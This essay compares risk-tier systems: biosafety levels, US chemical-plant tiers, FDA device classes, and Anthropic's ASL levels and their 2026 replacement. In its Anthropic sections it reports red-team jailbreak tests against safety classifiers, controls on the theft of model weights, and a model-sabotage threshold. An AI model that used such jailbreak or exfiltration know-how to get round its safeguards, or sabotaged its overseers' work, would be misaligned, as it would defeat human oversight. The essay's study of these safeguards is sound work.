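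Case-by-case assessment also requires evidence that laboratories may not have. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a project involving WHO, found gaps in the evidence behind common safety practices and warned that unsound practices can give workers a false sense of security. *Hendra and Nipah viruses*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers still lack good data on the viruses' infectious dose and on how well inactivation works. It concludes that assessing each activity may lead to stricter containment than better evidence would justify. Case-by-case assessment can therefore take considerably more work than the old rule and lead to the same caution.

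Enforcement was already weak under the old system. The American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is advisory, although it acknowledges that some people use it as a regulation. *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* points out that no international body sets common standards and monitors whether laboratories meet them. This lack of oversight matters more when laboratories have more discretion, because a regulator then has to examine their reasoning as well as their equipment.

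### What Anthropic borrowed

Anthropic described its levels in 2023 as "modeled loosely" on the US biosafety levels. Each level adds stricter measures to those below it, and the company committed to pause training or delay a release if it could not meet the level a model required. WHO similarly insists that work should not go ahead without the controls.

A footnote in this policy gave "ASL-3" two meanings: mainly a set of safety measures, but also a model whose capabilities call for them. Anthropic used one name for both the danger and the protection, although biologists had confused the two even with separate names. Three years earlier, WHO had rejected the automatic link between them.

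The policy did give some consideration to how people would use a model. It separated measures for storing a model from those for releasing it, and an ASL-3 model had to pass expert testing in each form of release, for instance with and without letting customers train it further. Anthropic also wanted evidence that testers had failed to get catastrophic help from the model, and said a promise to run the tests was not enough. A similar rule about inactivated virus would have helped Beijing's general laboratory.

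The analogy is weakest on timing. Doctors have usually seen what a pathogen does to patients before a laboratory orders a sample, so the laboratory can build the right containment first. An AI developer learns what a model can do by training and then testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels would cover systems nobody had built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it". The company therefore specified measures only up to ASL-3 in its policy and promised to define the capabilities and tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

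The two systems also deal with different threats. WHO defines biosafety as preventing accidental exposure and release, and treats theft and misuse separately, as biosecurity. Much of Anthropic's policy concerns people who want to steal or misuse a model. An air filter keeps working if staff maintain it, but a misuse filter may stop working as soon as somebody finds a new jailbreak.

Biology's closest equivalent to a new AI model is an unidentified specimen from an outbreak. WHO advises laboratories to treat all such material as potentially infectious while they gather information about it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, a model stayed at ASL-2 unless tests found warning signs of ASL-3 capabilities. The company intended those tests to give early warning, but the safety of this default still depends on how well they can rule out danger.

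## Chemical plants and medical devices rated high-risk without the matching controls

Unlike the certifiers of Thailand's laboratory rooms, two US regulators assigned the risk class first. They rated some chemical plants and types of medical device high-risk, but the controls that should have followed took years for thousands of plants and decades for some devices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined both delays.

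### Four tiers of chemical plants

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to stop terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing from them. Its rules list 322 chemicals, with a threshold quantity for each, such as 10,000 pounds of butane or 15 pounds of oxygen difluoride. Any site that held at least the threshold quantity of a listed chemical had to complete an online survey. These sites included some universities and food manufacturers as well as chemical companies. The department used the answers to identify the high-risk sites and gave each a preliminary tier, from 1 (the highest risk) to 4. The site then submitted an assessment of its weak points, and the department assigned a final tier.

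Every tier led to the same sequence of duties:

1. The site wrote a security plan that addressed the programme's standards, of which there were 18, on matters such as fences, access and computer security. It could choose its own measures if they achieved the required result.
2. The department reviewed the plan. If the plan looked adequate, inspectors visited to check that it was accurate, and the department then approved it.
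3. After approval, inspectors came back to check that the site was doing what it had promised.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) reports that by January 2013 the department had assigned final tiers to 3,495 sites: 117 in tier 1 (the most dangerous), 406 in tier 2, 1,040 in tier 3 and 1,932 in tier 4. The department had approved 18 security plans, all in the second half of 2012 and all with conditions. Even if all 18 plans were for tier 1 sites, 99 of those sites had no approved plan more than five years after the programme began.

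Reviewers had not yet started on about 3,120 plans. The department expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so approving them all would take roughly 7 to 9 years. GAO expected the full system, including compliance inspections, to take 8 to 10 years. That estimate left out about 900 more high-risk sites still waiting for a final tier.

This was policy–practice decoupling by the regulator. But the figures don't measure how well the sites were protected. A plant could have had good fences and guards without an approved plan, and approval does not by itself put security measures in place.

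### What the tiers left out

The department had spent its first years mostly on sorting sites into risk tiers, but GAO also found serious gaps in that work. The department's rules called for a risk score based on the consequences of a successful attack, the threat (how likely an attack was) and the site's vulnerability (how likely an attack was to succeed), and all three parts had gaps.

- The department counted deaths and injuries but no economic damage. Officials said they had lacked the data and the means to process it when the programme began.
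- It ignored threat for the roughly 90% of sites where the concern was theft. Officials said they could not predict where a thief would use a stolen chemical. GAO pointed out that the same was true of sabotage, for which the department did estimate threat. For sabotage and for releases at the site, it used threat data that was five years old, and officials said they had not known this.
- It treated every site as equally vulnerable. Sites had answered many questions about their security, but officials did not use the answers because owners tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses.

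Because the tiers left out vulnerability, they were close to ratings of inherent risk. A plant with excellent guards and a plant with none could have the same tier, and officials did not expect to move a site to a lower tier for improving its security. That is a defensible way to decide who needs a plan, since a site that could lower its tier by reporting better security would have a reason to exaggerate. But officials could not tell from the tiers where protection was weakest.

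The department also rated some sites too high because its model for chemical releases contained faulty data. When it corrected the data in 2011, about 250 sites moved to a lower tier, and about 100 of those then left the programme.

Sites had little chance of spotting such errors, because the department did not tell them how it calculated tiers and had classified parts of the models as secret. Of 11 trade associations that answered GAO's questions, nine said the department's outreach had not helped their members understand the tiers. Three said the secrecy could make it harder for owners to decide how to reduce risk. The department's own managers did not fully know the reasons for key decisions, because their predecessors had kept few records, and they told GAO that much of their account was a best guess.

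Two years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) found a more basic problem with the data. Sites with toxic chemicals had to report how far a dangerous cloud could spread, but the department did not check the figure for sites it had not rated high-risk for a toxic release. GAO recalculated the distance for a random sample and estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such sites had reported it wrongly. One site reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was 2.4 miles, which gives a circle around the plant with about seven times the area. Errors like this could keep a dangerous site out of the tiers.

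The department then rebuilt its method, with outside reviewers and a national laboratory, to cover all three parts of risk. By February 2018 it had reassessed almost all the sites. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), 889 sites without a tier became high-risk, 430 lost their tier, and 1,345 moved between tiers. About 57% of the sites that were high-risk under both methods changed tier. Some had changed the chemicals they held, but much of the movement came from better estimates of the harm an attack would do. If the department had enforced its original tiers promptly, it would have directed some of the effort to the wrong sites.

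### How the department cleared the backlog

The department had not approved any plans by December 2011, when an internal memo leaked to the press. In the memo, managers said the delay occurred because the department could not hire people with the right skills, the review process was too complicated, and nobody had yet developed a process for compliance inspections.

A shortage of staff explains only part of this. GAO reports that by 2012 the department had devoted about $442 million to the programme and had authority for 242 full-time positions, and that its field staff had grown from about 30 to more than 100. But the reviewers had no guidance on how to judge a plan as a whole. They treated the 18 standards as fixed requirements, although Congress had wanted sites to choose their own measures. Under an interim process that began in late 2011, specialists read their parts of each plan one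 after another, and thousands of plans then had to pass through one quality reviewer.

In July 2012 the department began having teams of specialists review each plan together. They sent plans with gaps straight back to the site, where an inspector helped to fix them. Reviewers also stopped requiring a perfect plan before sending inspectors. By April 2015 only about 900 plans remained, and GAO expected the department to finish them in 9 to 12 months. Officials attributed the progress to a more efficient review, updated guidance and a new case management system. The department had not recorded how long the old process took, so nobody can measure how much each change contributed.

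Setting priorities doesn't explain the delay either, because the tiers had already set them. Tiers 1 and 2 held 523 sites, about 15% of the total. At 30 to 40 approvals a month, the department could have approved plans for all of them in 13 to 17 months. In early 2013 it planned to do roughly that, finishing tier 1 by the end of the year and tier 2 by the middle of 2014. The tiers helped the department decide which plans to review first, but only once it was able to review them.

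Serbu (2016) reported in *DHS eliminates federal anti-terrorism inspection backlog* that the department had cleared the backlog, which had earlier been estimated to last at least until the end of the decade. In 2018 GAO confirmed that the backlog of plans was gone.

Outside pressure probably helped. The leaked memo alarmed members of Congress, who asked GAO for audits. In December 2014 Congress renewed the programme for four years and ordered more audits. But officials said they had been working on a new process before the memo was finished, and they introduced it nine months before GAO published its 2013 findings. The audits therefore did not start the change, though they may have kept up its pace.

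### From approved plans to working fences

By February 2015 inspectors had returned to 69 sites, and GAO found that 34 of them had missed the deadline for at least one measure in their approved plans. The department had no written procedure for handling missed deadlines. It gave some sites more extra time than others and did not always schedule another inspection.

Inspections then increased from 50 in the 2014 fiscal year to 1,571 in 2017. By May 2018 the department had carried out 3,553, and GAO reports that only two had led to an order to correct a failure. At one of these sites, the plan described a chain-link fence and an alarm on the gate of the cage that held the chemicals, but inspectors found no evidence of either. At the other, they could not confirm that the intrusion detection system was working. Both sites later complied. The department had also issued five other orders since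 2015, mostly to sites that had failed to submit an acceptable plan, with penalties totaling less than $39,000.

Officials attributed the low number of orders to their policy of helping sites comply. That is plausible, since inspectors could get a gap fixed without making a formal finding. It also means that a site that fell short usually got advice and more time, so the threat of punishment was weak. Still, the sites faced a visit from an inspector who would look for the fence, and few AI companies face an equivalent inspection.

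There is little evidence that all this made the sites safer. In 2018 the department was developing a way to score the security measures in a site's plan at submission and again at approval. GAO pointed out that this would not measure how much less vulnerable the site became once it had put the measures in place and inspectors had checked them. Terrorist attacks on American chemical plants are so rare that their absence doesn't show the programme worked. The programme had largely overcome policy–practice decoupling, in which rules are adopted but not carried out, but nobody had ruled out means–ends decoupling, in which rules are carried out but don't achieve their purpose.

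### The lapse of 2023

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a Senate motion to consider the bill failed shortly before the recess.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme by then, could no longer inspect the sites, require them to report their chemicals or make them carry out their security plans, according to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

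Four months later, Murray (2023) described the effects in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Before the lapse, inspectors had visited about 160 sites a month, and more than a third of the visits had found security gaps, which the sites then had to fix. CISA had also checked about 9,000 names a month against a list of suspected terrorists. Murray estimated that at least 200 new sites had acquired dangerous chemicals since the lapse without entering the programme. Murray was CISA's head of chemical security and was urging Congress to renew the programme, and the estimates assume that earlier rates would have continued. However, CISA had certainly lost the legal power to make the roughly 3,200 sites it had identified as high-risk keep up their protection.

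### Three classes of medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem for much longer. The Medical Device Amendments, a 1976 law, divide devices into three classes. The table is based on GAO's *Medical Devices* (2009).

| Class | Examples | Controls | Review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressors, reading glasses | General rules, such as good manufacturing practice | Often none; otherwise the 510(k) route |
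| II | Powered bone drills, electrocardiographs | General rules and, where needed, special ones, such as patient registries | Usually the 510(k) route |
| III | Pacemakers, replacement heart valves | General rules and individual approval | Full approval, as Congress intended |

For full approval, a manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data, and FDA inspects the factory. The lighter route, named after section 510(k) of the law on food, drugs and cosmetics, requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use and the same technology, or the manufacturer must show that any new technology is as safe and effective and raises no different safety questions. Most 510(k) applications contain no clinical data.

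The older device may have reached the market because it was similar to an even older one. GAO notes that a manufacturer in 2008 could compare its device with the twentieth version of a device on sale before 1976. Small changes between versions can add up to a large difference from the original.

The 1976 law let class III device types already on the market, and new devices substantially equivalent to them, use the lighter route until FDA issued a regulation that required full approval or moved the type to a lower class. Congress meant this exception to be temporary, but by the late 1980s many types still had it. In 1990 Congress told FDA to decide by December 1995 whether each type belonged in class III. FDA then had to set a schedule for requiring full approval of those that did, but the law set no deadline for the approvals to begin.

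### High-risk devices on the lighter route

GAO found that in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices, covering 24 device types, through the 510(k) route. It gave full approval to 170 original applications over the same period, so more new class III submissions succeeded through the lighter route than through the one Congress had intended. In its own database, FDA marked two-thirds of the 228 as implantable, life-sustaining or a significant risk to patients, compared with a quarter of the class II devices it cleared.

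The lighter review still gave FDA some control over class III devices, though less than their class called for. FDA found 29% of the class III submissions not substantially equivalent, compared with 3% of those in classes I and II. Manufacturers' associations told GAO that the process was rigorous and let FDA ask for the information it needed.

FDA had known about the gap since at least 1994, when it drew up a plan for 117 types of device that still had the exception. It put 15 of them in a high-priority group because they presented an "unreasonably high risk to public health". The table shows what had happened to all 117 by October 2008.

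| FDA's grouping in 1994 | Types | Moved to a lower class | Full approval now required | Lighter route still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Others in use that FDA expected to keep in class III | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Likely to move to a lower class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Little used or no longer used | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The FDA had settled 98 of the 117 device types, but its progress was smaller than that count suggests, because hardly anybody used 39 of the 53 types for which it now required full approval.

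### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal artificial hip, a metal ball turns in a metal socket, and the rubbing can shed debris that damages the surrounding tissue. FDA regulated two types, which differ in whether the surgeon cements the socket in place. It put both in the high-priority group in 1994 and planned to propose rules for the whole group by 1996.

In 2002 FDA rejected a petition to move the hip implants to a lower class. GAO reports that FDA received another petition in 2005 and was still reviewing it in October 2008. The lighter route remained available in the meantime. In the five years that GAO examined, FDA cleared 18 submissions for the uncemented type and two for the cemented type.

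In August 2010 DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, recalled its ASR metal-on-metal hips worldwide. FDA had cleared the version sold in the United States through the 510(k) route. Data from the joint registry for England and Wales had shown that about one in eight patients with an ASR hip needed another operation within five years. In February 2016 FDA began requiring full approval for both types of metal-on-metal hip, 40 years after the law that created class III and 22 years after the agency had made these hips a priority.

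Requiring full approval might not have kept the ASR off the market, because a short clinical trial can miss a problem that develops over five years. But the FDA would normally have had clinical data on the hip itself before surgeons began implanting it, instead of an argument that it resembled earlier hips.

### FDA's explanations

When GAO asked for a timetable in 2008, FDA officials did not give one. They said the agency would deal with the remaining device types as its resources and priorities allowed. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees FDA, agreed with GAO that FDA should act quickly. It pointed out that FDA had already dealt with most of the types, and mentioned limited resources and competing deadlines.

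FDA was short of money, which gave it a strong reason to leave the lighter 510(k) route open. In 2005 a full review cost the agency about $870,000 on average, and a 510(k) review cost about $18,200. At those rates, full review of all 342 class III submissions that went through 510(k) would have cost about $290 million more over five years. The true figure would have been lower, since some manufacturers would have dropped their devices and the rest would have paid higher fees.

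Cost is a weaker explanation for why FDA did not at least decide which device types belonged in class III. It could have moved the types that didn't belong there to a lower class and kept the cheap review for them. Deciding this takes evidence and a formal procedure, but not a full review of every product.

The argument from priorities fits the record poorly. By 2008 FDA had settled 11 of the 15 high-priority types, or 73%. It had settled 74% of the other types that it expected to keep in class III, 77% of the likely candidates for a lower class, and 98% of the types in little use. The types that worried FDA most had moved no faster than the rest. They may have been the hardest to settle, because their safety questions were unresolved and manufacturers had more to lose. That would explain the pace without implying neglect, but it would also mean that the difficulty of a decision affected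 how quickly FDA acted more than the danger to patients did.

Congress's 1995 deadline did not solve this either. When FDA missed it, manufacturers could keep using the lighter route, so they lost nothing by the delay and FDA saved money, while patients carried the risk. Chemical sites could likewise keep operating while their plans waited for review, and European lawmakers have since postponed duties for AI systems already classed as high-risk. Under an if-then commitment, at least on paper, the developer has to wait instead.

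In 2011 GAO's *Medical Devices*, an update for Congress, found that FDA had begun to act on the 2009 recommendation but made limited progress. Cardiovascular Business' *GAO says FDA needs stricter policies for some device approvals, recalls* reported an estimated 67 further 510(k) clearances for such devices since the 2009 audit. In 2012 Congress let FDA require full approval by order, a simpler procedure than making a regulation, and FDA did so for the hips in 2016.

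The audit, the recall and the 2012 law all came before the order, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The audit alone wasn't enough, since clearances continued after it. The recall gave FDA evidence of harm that was hard to dismiss, and the law removed part of the procedural obstacle. The chemical programme caught up sooner, largely because its managers could redesign their own review process, whereas FDA had to take a formal legal step for each type of device.

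## Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and the move away from levels

Unlike the chemical plants and device makers, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards were not ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. By the end of February 2026, it had built the ASL-3 safeguards and dropped the commitment to pause.

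### The pause and its exceptions

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model during training each time its "effective compute," which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning before the model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down its weights and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also committed to planning its finances so that it could afford a pause.

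Under the policy, Anthropic would judge a model's danger as if other companies' models did not exist, because it did not think a catastrophic risk from someone else's model made the same risk acceptable in its own. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, was stricter in one important way. Anthropic now had to show that a model was well below a threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. Other changes loosened the policy. Early signs that a model could copy itself and operate without human help would have required ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, but now led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought those abilities dangerous enough to require the safeguards. It also admitted to finishing one round of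 tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six because rushed tests were less informative. These explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic was deciding when to relax rules that it had to follow itself.

The emergency exception also grew. GovAI notes that version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic's commitment to pause was therefore conditional long before 2026.

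### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards were divided into a deployment standard and a security standard.

The deployment standard covered persistent attempts to misuse a released model. Anthropic had to identify the likely threats, build several layers of defence and have testers attack them. The tests had to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The company also had to fix new jailbreaks quickly, keep monitoring the system, vet any customer who received a less restricted version, and protect copies of the model that ran on partners' computers.

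The security standard addressed theft of the model weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state hackers who attack many targets at once, but not by a state that singled out Anthropic. The company expected 5–10% of its staff to be needed for security or related work.

These requirements were fairly specific, and Anthropic wrote most of them before any of its models needed them. In October 2024, seven months before it first used the main safeguards, it also published a non-binding plan that described them. It did much less to prepare for ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it described capabilities that it expected would require ASL-4, but it left the safeguards for a future update and never clearly defined them.

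### The launch of Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard, calling the change a minor revision. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

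The excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic did require a second person's approval for anyone who wanted access to the weights, but it no longer had to show that its controls would stop such an employee. Eight days after this change, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put the ASL-3 standards into effect. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to fit the safeguards it had ready, though it may have been clarifying a standard always aimed mainly at outsiders.

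The release is much better evidence for the policy. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its announcement of 22 May, Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards so that they would be working before it was sure it needed them.

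Anthropic applied the safeguards before anybody was certain of the tier, which is the opposite of substituting a tier for safeguards. The wording confused some readers. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Anthropic had technically not broken its original commitment, because it treated the model as ASL-3 without finding that it was ASL-3. The safeguards were the same either way, so the distinction made no difference to someone trying to misuse the model.

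### The safeguards and the evidence for them

The main deployment safeguard is a set of classifiers, AI models that Anthropic trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. They check the user's messages and the model's output, and block the answer if they detect something dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons at launch, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

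Slower and more thorough classifiers search past conversations for anything the first ones missed. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, and Anthropic vets them. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions in a field. It hires firms to look for such jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

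To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access soon expires. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow transfer gives security staff time to notice a theft. In May 2025 this control was still preliminary, and the limits were higher than Anthropic wanted. At that time, 5.2% of its staff worked in security or related areas, just inside the range it had set.

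Most of the published evidence concerns the classifiers. The first four rows of the table come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The last row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested a newer system.

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version | Nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's | Anthropic released a different version |
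| Public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons | 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question; four of them answered all eight, after about 50 hours each on average | Anthropic released smaller classifiers, trained on a different subject |
| Automated test of the classifiers Anthropic was preparing to release, with 10,000 examples | They blocked 99.7% | The attacks used known methods |
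| Retraining on the first half of a set of recorded attacks | Success on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53% | The later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones |
| Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer system | No attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives | A more determined or better-equipped attacker might do better |

These tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous answers, and nobody knows how many attacks the safeguards have prevented, if any. Anthropic also ran the tests or paid for them. Even so, the improvement is large. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, but afterwards a skilled person typically needed days of work to find one. Successful jailbreaks also often make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods on Claude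 Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

The safeguards can be broken. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the newer system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Whether the safeguards met the ASL-3 standard depends on how strictly one reads it. The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic interpreted this as putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon, and acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible. It expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than about 10 to 20% of days. Anthropic argued that this was good enough because a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and the company would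 usually block the jailbreak before the novice had finished. It admitted that its protection was weaker against somebody who needed only a little help. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

That estimate is still more informative than the label "ASL-3". It describes how often Anthropic expected its protection to fail, so an outsider can dispute the number or the assumption that attackers need sustained help.

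The safeguards also had drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about one in 260. The newer system refuses about one in 2,000 and, according to Cunningham and colleagues' comparisons, uses less than 4% of the computing that the original system used. A company that only wanted a label would have had little reason to accept the first system's drawbacks or spend a year reducing them.

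### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic gave three reasons.

One problem was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". The company had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and hoped that a clear crossing would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, models came close to thresholds and nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question for biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could apply safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for making everybody else do the same.

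The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the highest levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could instead have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. This would have been a nearly pure case of risk tiers replacing the work of reducing risks. The company could have announced ever higher levels with safeguards chosen because it could already meet them, and few outsiders would have been able to tell. The May 2025 footnote was a small step in that direction, since it narrowed a level just before Anthropic had to meet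 it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table covers three of its four thresholds. The fourth concerns models that could automate or greatly speed up research.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training use a model to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that the model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
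| Teams with expert support use a model to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security for the weights |
| A model with wide access inside an important organisation sabotages its work | Publish the model's abilities, the monitoring in place and the level of risk | A strong argument that the model will not do this |

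Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. Its plan for the second row falls short of its own recommendation. Readers can now see that gap, whereas the old policy did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards at all.

Anthropic now uses the levels only as names for safeguards it already has. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and asks instead for an argument that the risk is low, however a developer achieves that. Outsiders find such an argument harder to check than a required control, which was also a drawback of WHO's move away from biosafety levels.

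Anthropic still says it would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over its competitors and could not yet make a strong case that the model was safe, or if all its competitors with similar models had strong safeguards and it did not. In most other cases, it no longer promises to wait. It argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace. This reverses its position in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' models in its favour. In April 2026 it added a clarification that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can.

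Anthropic now lists public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as ambitious but not binding. In April it reported that it had achieved two of them, which were to launch research projects on unusually strong security and to write an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than securing the model weights, so goals like these could make progress look faster than it is. However, Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

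### Whether the commitment gave way

Anthropic concluded that the levels made it build stronger safeguards, especially the classifiers. The order of events supports this, since the company published a plan for the safeguards, built them, and deployed them before it knew it needed them. But some other companies have since built similar classifiers for biological weapons, so Anthropic might have done so without a policy, though it counts their adoption as part of its influence.

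Critics focus on what happened to the higher levels. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, while accepting that it was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking its policy later. In an online exchange about the original policy, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

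Anthropic's staff partly accept this. Drake Thomas, an employee who prefers version 3.0, admitted that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and called this poor judgement. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the lines were, and did not promise that they would never move.

Even Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy and should face consequences for breaking it. Such consequences matter for any voluntary scheme. Karnofsky's case for public commitments depended on companies being embarrassed to fall short. If a company can change the commitment first, and most people accept its reasons, it has less to be embarrassed about.

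Mowshowitz recounts that almost all mainstream coverage took the critics' view, describing the change as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Anthropic "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and *Time* reported that the company was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had never trusted the policy, could recall only one AI company leader who had kept a safety promise when it required a major sacrifice. These reactions are about whether Anthropic keeps its word and add little about how well its safeguards work.

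GovAI's position is between the two sides. Its analysts were at first mainly worried about the loss of the promise to pause, because a company that releases an inadequately protected model after promising to wait attracts far more criticism than one that publishes a report admitting the risk. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. GovAI preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. The analysts had never thought a pause likely, and they noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard.

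The critics are right that Anthropic met its commitment when the safeguards were affordable, and withdrew it before reaching levels where they might have been prohibitively expensive. ASL-3 is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept a promise to pause when pausing was costly. But ASL-3 did have a practical effect, even though the higher levels failed. People who tried to get weapons advice from Claude Opus 4 faced safeguards that earlier models had lacked.

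### Risk Reports as an alternative to levels

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A level mainly records which safeguards a model needs, but in a Risk Report Anthropic has to explain what its models can do, who might misuse them, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The reports cover all released models, and unreleased ones that Anthropic thinks add significant risk.

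In its first *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of sabotage by its own models. It rated the risk from new types of weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". These ratings are also labels, but they describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place, whereas the old thresholds described what a model could do without them. If Anthropic switched off its classifiers, it would have to give a worse rating to report the risk honestly.

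Karnofsky also considers it an advantage that no rating automatically blocks a release. This removes the pressure he had felt to declare models below a threshold and makes it easier to write an honest report.

It is also easier to ignore. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the policy prevents Anthropic from releasing a finished model, and that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has made a strong argument. This is slightly overstated, since the Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve relevant releases, and the board must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. But the officer and the board are both part of Anthropic. Chris Painter of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

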